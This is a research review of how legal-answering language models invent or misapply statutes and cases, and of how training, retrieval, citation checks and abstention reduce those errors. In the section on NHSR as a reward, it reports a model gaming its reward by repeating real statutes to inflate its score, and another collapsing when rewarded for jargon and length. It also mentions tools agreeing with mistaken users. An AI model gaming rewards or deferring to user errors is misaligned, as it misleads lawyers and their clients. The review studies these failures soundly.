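Even after HIPO training, about 62% of the statutes GLM4 cited failed the check, so a lawyer would still have to look up every one.

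Hu and colleagues also compared HIPO with RAG, giving untrained models the three statutes that best matched each question. They report only how closely the answers resembled the reference answers. On METEOR, a measure of shared wording, GLM4 scored 0.295 with retrieved statutes and 0.407 with HIPO. This does not show that training reduces hallucination more than retrieval does, because HIPO trained the model on answers by GPT-4-turbo, which also drafted most of the reference answers, so similar wording is expected. A model given the right statute could copy the text exactly and might well have a higher NHSR, but they do not report that score for RAG.

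### Rewarding correct citations

Later projects mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

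Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This method suits citations because a program can easily check an article number.

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models to answer legal questions and cite sections from the retrieved law. Training rewarded each response with up to 1 point for correct formatting, 0.5 for citing only sections the model had received, and up to 1 for citation F1 against the reference list, plus points for similarity in meaning to the reference answer.

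The training questions covered commercial law. The table gives citation F1 on new commercial law questions and on tax rulings, which were not part of the training.

| Model | Commercial: untrained | Commercial: SFT | Commercial: GRPO | Tax: untrained | Tax: SFT | Tax: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
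| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On commercial law, GRPO beat SFT for all three models. On tax, SFT made every model's citations worse, while GRPO improved citations for the two models previously trained on Thai text and worsened them for the third. Training on one field of law therefore doesn't reliably improve citations in another. The search also limits the scores, since even a model that made the best use of the retrieved sections could reach only 0.92 on commercial law and 0.48 on tax.

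Training OpenThaiGPT1.5 with a reward for citations alone raised its citation F1 on commercial law from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer and contradicted it more often than before training. Training with rewards for both citations and answers raised citation F1 further, to 0.70.

Some projects instead use a language model to score the legal content of answers. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assesses, among other things, whether article numbers and their content match the official texts. If it does this from memory, the rewards may often be wrong, given how poorly its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, quoted statutes on LegalHalBench.

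### When the statute rate becomes the reward

In November 2026 the lead author of HIPO published a test of NHSR as a training reward. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used a version of NHSR that accepts accurate excerpts from a provision. They further trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with two methods, both of which rewarded a high NHSR as well as good performance on the legal task. Ordinary GRPO kept the NHSR reward throughout. Their own method, LABPO, removes an extra reward when it stops helping and returns the model to its best earlier state.

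| Training | NHSR reward | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| SFT and GRPO | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| SFT and LABPO | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With GRPO, the reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model hardly improved at choosing the provisions that the court had cited. It had learned to repeat real statutes. An answer that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 50%. If it cites the real one nine times and the invented one once, it scores 90%.

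Repetition can explain most of the increase. Before GRPO, an answer had roughly 1.5 false citations (46% of 3.18). With the same number of false citations among 12.46, the score would have been about 0.88. This is an estimate because the published score averages the rates of individual answers.

HIPO uses NHSR only to select questions, so it puts less direct pressure on the model to repeat citations. Repetition can't be ruled out as a contributor to the 38.4%, because the number of citations is unpublished. Counting each statute only once per answer would prevent this kind of inflation.

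Rewarding a model for how its answers look can make it perform much worse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of correctness. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving a final answer in the required form. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which probably cut off many of the answers. The case names the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses all passed a format check, so such a check cannot replace looking up the cases in a database.

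*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a reward based on legal rules, which would be harder to earn through repetition or style. The approach translates law into a formal language that a program can verify, with tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples. This would work only if the translation were correct.

### Recognizing a good answer and writing one

DPO can also use preference pairs made without legal experts. Ovcharov took citations from 2,244 Ukrainian court decisions and corrupted them, for example by changing the article number or the name of the code. A small model trained on these pairs preferred the correct version 99.7% of the time. But the two versions came from the same template and differed in only one citation. About a quarter of the wrong citations also used article numbers between 9000 and 9999, which no Ukrainian code has, so the model could have rejected many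 of them because the number was too high. Ovcharov acknowledges that the result does not show the model writes better citations.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used more natural errors. Four models answered 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, sometimes without the passage they needed. A language model labelled the answers, and the researchers paired them so that the preferred answer was the supported one, or a refusal when the passage was missing. Training a reward model mainly on this data also improved its choices between answers on a US test about housing statutes by 16.2 percentage points. This is encouraging evidence that the skill transfers between jurisdictions, but the test measures how well a model judges answers. To find out whether the reward model reduces hallucination, a developer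 would still have to use it to train another model and count the hallucinations in what that model writes.

### Other legal systems, amended laws and newer models

The strongest recent results for statutes again come from Chinese law. Hu, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 2.7 million examples from court documents, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning was about four times as long as the answers, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have given it most of the weight in the loss. They instead averaged the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, then weighted the two averages equally.

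| Model | Citation F1 on ChJGBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B with SFT | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B with SFT and LABPO | 0.689 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.644 |

A small trained model beat much larger general models from late 2025, all of which now have successors. As with HIPO, SFT produced most of the gain. The comparison favours the trained model because its training data and the test both come from Chinese court cases. On LawBench's task of predicting the applicable article, the same training raised the small model's score only from 0.792 to 0.848, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.865 without it.

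The method also worked on US legal tasks after training on 35,965 examples of case law. Accuracy on questions about causation rose from 87.3% to 96.4%. These percentages suggest the test had only 55 questions, which would mean the model answered five more correctly. None of the three US tasks measured invented citations.

Amendments are a particular problem for models that memorize statutes. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite Chinese provisions from different years. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used 312 questions on German law to study two errors that amendments can cause: applying an outdated rule, and applying a new rule to events that an older one governs. Retraining on current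 statutes could correct the first error but might make the second more common.

Fan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search for the version of a statute in force at the relevant time. Its training questions covered 13 amendment versions of Chinese statutes. When asked to recite an article, the model earned a reward only if its text was almost identical to the correct version. They report that it beat other systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on temporal consistency. Part of this gain probably comes from its search tool, which filters out provisions not in force on the relevant date, so the result does not show that the model remembers old law better.

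Training on statutes also leaves out court decisions. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* found that models hallucinated court decisions far more often than laws. A model could learn a country's statutes, at least until they change, because they are a limited set of texts, but courts issue new decisions every day.

The projects that trained models to write better legal answers used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hu, Xiao and colleagues note that they lacked the resources to test larger ones. The largest current models may already have learned more of the law, so the same training might improve them less.

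## Giving the model legal texts to answer from

A model learns the law as it stood when its training data ended. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that on a law school exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can avoid this error because developers can add a new decision to the searchable collection without retraining the model.

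### From the question to a cited answer

Suppose the veteran who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks how long there is to appeal. A typical legal RAG system answers in five steps:

1. **Split the texts.** A program cuts statutes and court decisions into passages, often of a few hundred words.
2. **Index the passages.** A small language model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second index may record which words each passage contains.
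3. **Search.** The program turns the question into a vector too and compares it with those of the passages. It may also look for shared words, which helps with exact terms such as a rule number.
4. **Rank and filter.** A slower model can compare the question with each of the best candidates again. The system may also remove passages from the wrong jurisdiction or date, and it keeps perhaps ten.
5. **Write the answer.** The language model receives the question and the remaining passages, with instructions to answer from them and cite them.

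A common measure of similarity in the third step is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

An early mistake can make the answer wrong even if every later step works. If the program splits the ordinary 30-day deadline and the 60-day deadline for cases against the government into separate passages, the search may return only the first. The model can then quote its source accurately, link to the real text and still give the veteran the wrong deadline.

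### When the search misses the right law

Search programs look for text that resembles the question, but the law that answers it may be worded differently. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was really about negligence, and the tool had to identify that issue before it could search for the right law.

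A system can also rely on the wrong source because its wording resembles the question's. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

Finding the right provisions is even harder in complex cases. In the German exam cases that Zubaer and colleagues collected, the facts cite four different provisions on average, while the sample solutions cite 52. The search methods they tested found between 3.5% and 9.6% of the needed provisions in their top ten results. If each result is one provision, ten results could cover at most about 19% of the 52, so the best method reached about half of the maximum. But with 50 results it still found only 23.9%.

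Keeping more search results is not a complete remedy, because Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which longer inputs made models perform worse even when the search was perfect. They also discuss two test sets by Zheng and colleagues (2025), one of US bar exam questions and one of yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Adding legal reasoning to the search query helped several search methods find more of the relevant texts but did not consistently make the answers more accurate.

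*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Alami, 2024) tests only whether a system finds the relevant passages, so a good score does not show that a model will use them correctly. Lou and Shin include it among the test sets with tidied-up questions, whereas people without a lawyer may leave out terms that the search needs. Conversations are also hard to search from, because a follow-up such as "What if he refuses?" contains almost nothing to match. In *LexRAG*, a 2025 test of legal conversations, the best recall was 33%, according to LLRX.

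### When the source does not apply or the model misreads it

General tests of RAG often assume that every document in the collection is true and applicable. Legal collections also contain overruled cases, repealed statutes and law from other jurisdictions, and lawyers need many of these documents for research. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it answered with a case about deadlines in the tax court.

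Removing overruled cases only partly helps. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but it took the rule from that opinion's discussion of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. *Reynolds* had a positive symbol from LexisNexis's citation checker.

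A filter can also hide evidence of an error. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a warning flag, so the lawyer would see the outdated rule without the warning.

Even when given the right text, a model can confuse what a court decided with what the opinion merely reports. Westlaw's tool described a court as recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as valid law and cited the decision that had struck it down.

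Models can also hallucinate when the passages they are given cover only part of the answer. Lou and Shin cite research by Joren and colleagues (2025), in which leading models with too little information often hallucinated instead of declining to answer. The models became more confident as the researchers added more text that was still insufficient.

### The 2024 test of commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that nobody could suspect them of choosing the ones the tools got wrong.

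| Type of question | Number | Content or example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Legal doctrines, holdings and practice bar exam questions |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels was theft |
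| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. They graded the answers by hand for correctness and groundedness, counting false and misgrounded answers as hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
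|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |

Ask Practical Law AI searches practical guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not cases and statutes. It matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it so often gave no complete answer. If incomplete answers are left out, about 45% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

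Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If every word carried the same risk of hallucination, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 26% of its answers at Westlaw's average length. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools' hallucination rates.

Magesh and colleagues looked for causes by comparing the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. An answer could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

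| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These figures are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, which makes Westlaw's search look much better than Lexis+ AI's. Across all 202 questions, poor search contributed to hallucinations on about 7% of questions for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI. Reasoning errors contributed on about 20% for Westlaw and 5% for Lexis+ AI, so they mainly account for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. The researchers could not see exactly which passages each model received, so their diagnosis is uncertain.

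Surprisingly, the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other type. The grading was generous on these questions, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Das and colleagues later found high hallucination rates on such questions, using different systems and scoring methods.

Magesh and colleagues also gave the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents, and it hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX. That is 26 percentage points more than Lexis+ AI and 10 more than Westlaw. With 202 questions, the true difference between GPT-4 and Westlaw could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 points.

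These differences do not measure the effect of retrieval alone. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so its comparison with GPT-4 is the closer of the two, but the tool also has its own instructions and processing. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This may have made it less likely to answer "I don't know".

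### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this a comparison of apples and oranges. Thomson Reuters had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but it was referring to the Westlaw tool. The company objected in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research in cases and statutes.

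One published example drew particular criticism. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge officer, asked the Westlaw tool the same question and got the right answer.

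Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers added the tool to the study. The tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which supports the company's claim that it was better suited to the task, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

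LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, raised different objections. He told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination and that the researchers had used a wider definition of the term. He also pointed out that LexisNexis had released an upgraded version in late April, after the tests. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the upgrade.

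After the Westlaw results came out, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, reported on a Thomson Reuters blog that internal tests on hundreds of real research questions had shown about 90% accuracy. Dahn said two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. He suggested that the study found more errors because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

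The mix of questions could explain part of the gap. But dropping the most artificial type, false-premise questions, would probably not improve Westlaw's results, since the tools were most accurate on those. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, the kind the tools are mainly used for. Dahn's figure is hard to compare with the study's because "accuracy" may mean something different in each. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposed replacing "hallucination" with "error", because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

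In reply to the point about unusual questions, Magesh and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as the marketing implied, and chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most for those. They did not mean to estimate how often lawyers meet hallucinations in everyday use, and only the vendors know what their customers ask. Their results show that RAG had not solved the problem in the versions they tested, and even Dahn's figure leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate. The rates of 17% to 33% are out of date as estimates for the products on sale today.

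### Newer tests of whole products

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer tools in July 2025 on 200 US legal research questions from law firms, though the testers later dropped one question. It compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and readiness for use 10%.

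The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy alone, and the legal products scored 78% to 81%. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

ChatGPT searched the web by default, so this compared two kinds of retrieval. The comparison suggests that private legal databases helped more with finding good sources than with getting the answer right. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal products often search only their own databases.

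Vals AI measured accuracy, not hallucination. LLRX infers from the scores that about one answer in five contains errors, but graders could give partial credit and could deduct marks for omissions. An average of 80% could mean that one answer in five was completely wrong or that every answer had a minor fault.

The test was also easier than real research in one respect, because the questions specified which jurisdiction to search. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders did not take part, so the test did not re-evaluate Lexis+ AI or Westlaw.

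*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing an email to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks with Vincent AI (a legal RAG tool), two with o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval), and two without AI. According to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a later published version gives the number of students as 137.

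In this trial, work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at roughly the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced additional ones, LLRX reports. But o1-preview also improved the quality of the legal analysis. Productivity rose by 34% to 140%, according to Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*.

The finding is encouraging for RAG, but the two tools differed in more than retrieval. The students could also correct the output before handing in their work, so the hallucination rates depend on their checking as well as on the tools. Both tools date from 2024.

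*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's RAG tool, which had a small set of relevant briefs to work from. They found problems in 66% of its answers. This figure is not a hallucination rate, because it counts missing legal nuance and wordy or incomplete answers as well as hallucinated citations and wrong references to the briefs.

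No one appears to have published an independent hallucination rate for the current Lexis and Westlaw tools. Court cases show that errors still occur, but not how often. In April 2026, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Demir reports that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

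### The same model with and without legal texts

To isolate the effect of legal texts, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with and without those texts. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* did this with 21 exam questions and three models. The models saw sample questions and answers in both conditions, and in one they also received the relevant statutes. The table shows the mentions of laws and precedents that an annotator marked as hallucinated.

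| Model | Rate without statutes | Rate with statutes | Number without | Number with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 177 | 126 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% | 53 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16 | 17 |

Giving the models the statutes lowered the hallucination rate for all three, by 8 percentage points for o3, 12.5 for Claude 3 Opus and just over 1 for GPT-4o. The combined rate fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. GPT-4o's rate fell because it made more correct mentions, not because it produced fewer hallucinations.

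One of the researchers, who has legal training, picked the statutes by hand with the help of published answers. A real search would miss some of them and return irrelevant ones, so the reductions are probably larger than an ordinary RAG system would achieve with these models. A single annotator marked the hallucinations, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

The remaining errors may be largely about court decisions, which the researchers did not supply. Across all the answers in the study, court decisions had a hallucination rate of 66.9% and accounted for 44% of the hallucinations but only 15% of the mentions. The published results do not show how supplying the statutes affected each group separately.

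Having the right statutes also did little to improve how the models applied them. Among the answers that graders commented on, the share with complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 34% to 17%, while the share with complaints about weak application to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%.

Zubaer and colleagues found something similar in German exam essays, although they measured essay quality rather than hallucination. Provisions from an ordinary search raised scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly. Giving the models the provisions cited in the model solution raised every model's score, but only by 2 to 6 points. Better search would therefore have added little, at least for these models and cases.

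Retrieved statutes in *CitaLaw* and research tools in the tests by Drozdov and colleagues brought larger gains. However, neither these tests nor the comparison of HIPO with RAG measured a hallucination rate.

The benefit also depends on how well the search method suits the model. In Das and colleagues' GDPR results, switching from keyword search to search by meaning made GPT-5 hallucinate in more of its answers and GPT-4 in fewer. A developer who changes either the model or the search method therefore needs to retest the two together.

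## Checking answers afterwards and declining to answer

Training and retrieval don't remove every error, so many systems add a step after the model writes its draft. A program can look up the citations, replace false ones, have a second model check the draft, or withhold the answer. These steps remove errors, but they also remove some correct material or create extra work for the lawyer reading the result.

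### Looking up each citation

A lookup program finds each citation in the draft, searches for it in an index of real ones, and compares the case names. The names matter because the numbers in an invented citation can match a real case with a different name, as those for *Varghese* did. Hicks describes a free CourtListener service for developers that checks every US case citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find.

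Lookup works best when the list of valid citations is complete. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted legal references from court judgments, and a program tried several matching methods in turn to check whether each reference appeared in the judgment. The judgment served as the complete list. A client's question has no such list, because the relevant authority could be anywhere. CourtListener's collection is incomplete, so a system should mark citations it cannot find there as unverified rather than delete them.

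A lookup cannot tell whether a real source supports the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much this can matter for statutes and similar rules. An LLM judge sorted 5,140 citations by 15 models into three groups:

| Citation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real, but does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Does not exist | 1.6% |

Removing the non-existent citations would lower the share of bad citations only from 46.8% to 45.9%. Three legal experts agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers. None of the disagreements were false alarms, so the true share of bad citations may be higher.

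Some systems accept a citation only if it appears in a fixed collection of statutes. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026), a study of Ontario tenancy law, mentions an earlier system that reached zero hallucinations this way. If hallucination means citing something outside the collection, the filter guarantees a count of zero, even if every accepted citation is irrelevant.

A source can also exist but no longer be in force, and CourtListener does not record this. Adding a list of replaced documents helps only if the list is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four LLM judges a publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a direct lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges treated documents with no recorded replacement as still in force. They caught markedly fewer of the affected citations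 than from the texts alone, usually without comment. Labelling the record as incomplete largely corrected this for three of the four judges but also brought back their false alarms.

### Replacing a false statute with a real one

A program can replace a false provision with the real provision whose text is most similar, instead of deleting it. Hu and colleagues used this method to correct their training data, and tested it on 100 civil and criminal law questions for which existing models could not supply the right statutes. Three models answered the questions, a program replaced the statutes in each answer, and three legal practitioners judged whether each replacement was correct.

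| Model that wrote the answers | Correct replacements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| GLM4 9B | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% |

Between 16% and 26% of the replacements therefore failed. These failures are harder to notice than the original errors because the new citation has a real number and accurate text. If the program replaced 100 invented provisions in a draft and got 80 right, all 100 replacements would pass a lookup, although 20 would still be wrong.

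The method can fail because rules on different legal subjects can have similar wording. GPT-4o mini's invented rule on annulling a marriage mentioned a "significant misunderstanding". Article 147 of China's Civil Code is a real rule about serious misunderstandings, but it concerns transactions in general. A similarity search could easily choose it over Article 1053, which covers the concealed illness.

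Hu and colleagues call their test an extreme case because every statute in it needed correction. When they built their training data, they had a model check whether the original statute was relevant before replacing it, which helps explain why lawyers found few poor examples in that data. The high failure rate in the test is still a good reason to show users which citations a program has replaced.

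### A second model as checker

A second model can check whether a source supports a claim, but it needs access to the source. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the planted citation errors when it worked from memory and 84.4% when it could search. Searching takes many steps. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations and the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations.

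A system that finds errors in its draft must also repair them. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *L-MARS*, compared three systems on 100 US bar exam questions, all using GPT-5.4 mini to write the answers. The first searched the web once. The second kept searching until a judge component judged the evidence sufficient. The third also checked each claim after drafting and tried to replace any citation whose source it could not reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the claims in the final answers.

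| Claims in the final answers | One search | Repeated searches | With check after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Source supports part of it | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Source does not support it | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Source is unreachable | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| No citation | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |

After the check, the share of claims whose source did not support them or could not be reached fell from 56.5% to 37.3%. But the share of supported claims did not rise, and the share with no citation nearly tripled. When the system found no replacement for a broken citation, it deleted the citation and kept the claim.

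Yuan and Wang describe the check as a fix for unreachable sources rather than a general improvement. The combined score for citation precision and recall rose from 0.254 to 0.287, but this difference could be due to chance. The labels are uncertain because human reviewers agreed with Gemini less often than the researchers required in advance.

Demir tested a simpler arrangement, in which the system accepts an answer only if two models agree. Gemini 3.8 Flash and a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, separately chose the holding of a cited case. On 3,720 items, some of which had no correct option, adding the decision model halved the number of wrong citations.

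| | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |

An unnecessary review occurs when the system passes an item to a person although the right holding was available. The lawyer would have to review more than 12.7% of items, because that figure excludes items that rightly go to review, which count as correct outcomes.

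Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir uses a weight k:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the weighted error total per 100 items is 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 with the second model, so the check does not help. If a wrong citation is five times as bad as the other error (k = 5), the totals are 95.0 and 59.7, so the check does help. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research, and a sensible value would differ between an early internal memo and an appeal brief.

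### Letting several models vote

With three checkers, the result depends on how many must object before the system flags a claim. Suppose each checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and that their mistakes are independent. In a set of 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, the expected results would be:

| Rule | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms |
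|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 48 |
| Two of three must flag the claim | 45 | 7 |
| Any one of three can flag it | 50 | 135 |

Majority voting catches more errors and produces fewer false alarms. Flagging a claim whenever any checker objects catches almost all errors but produces many more false alarms. Enguehard and colleagues found that combining the two rules worked best for judging claims about contracts. They labelled a claim incorrect if any judge did, and otherwise used the majority label.

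Models often make the same mistakes. When Demir replaced a correct holding with a similar one from another case, all six text-generating models chose the substitute in one published example, so a vote among them would have approved it. Three of the four decision models correctly rejected every option. On PARCEL, a majority vote of seven models would have done slightly worse than the best single model.

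Asking one model several times helps even less. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared single answers with the majority of three answers from the same model, using 30 test items on contracts. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +1.1 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Terra with a fixed prompt, voting corrected 2.04% of the answers and changed 1.95% from right to wrong.

Having different models vote on an answer can improve accuracy further. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports results from a legal competition in which the best single combination of model and prompt scored 84.9%. A majority vote among nine combinations scored 91.9%, and a more elaborate voting system scored 93.0%. The researchers chose the nine by testing every possible group on validation questions, so the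 gain may be smaller on new questions. These scores measure the accuracy of the answers, and voting does not check the citations that accompany them.

### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid an error by giving no answer. An early legal test comes from El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*. They collected 8,920 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote a majority opinion or which country a law applies to. Eight small models answered them with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. The two main measures were:

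precision = correct answers ÷ questions answered

recall = correct answers ÷ all questions

The best precision came from SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, when the prompt also contained five sample answers. The instruction raised its precision from 62.9% to 81.2% and lowered its recall from 62.9% to 48.9%. Rounded to whole questions, its results on 100 questions would look like this:

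| | Must answer | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Correct | 63 | 49 |
| Wrong | 37 | 11 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37% | 18% |

The model gave 26 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. If its other answers stayed the same, only about a third of the 40 answers it withheld would have been right, so it was fairly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong. A model that declined at random would leave its precision unchanged.

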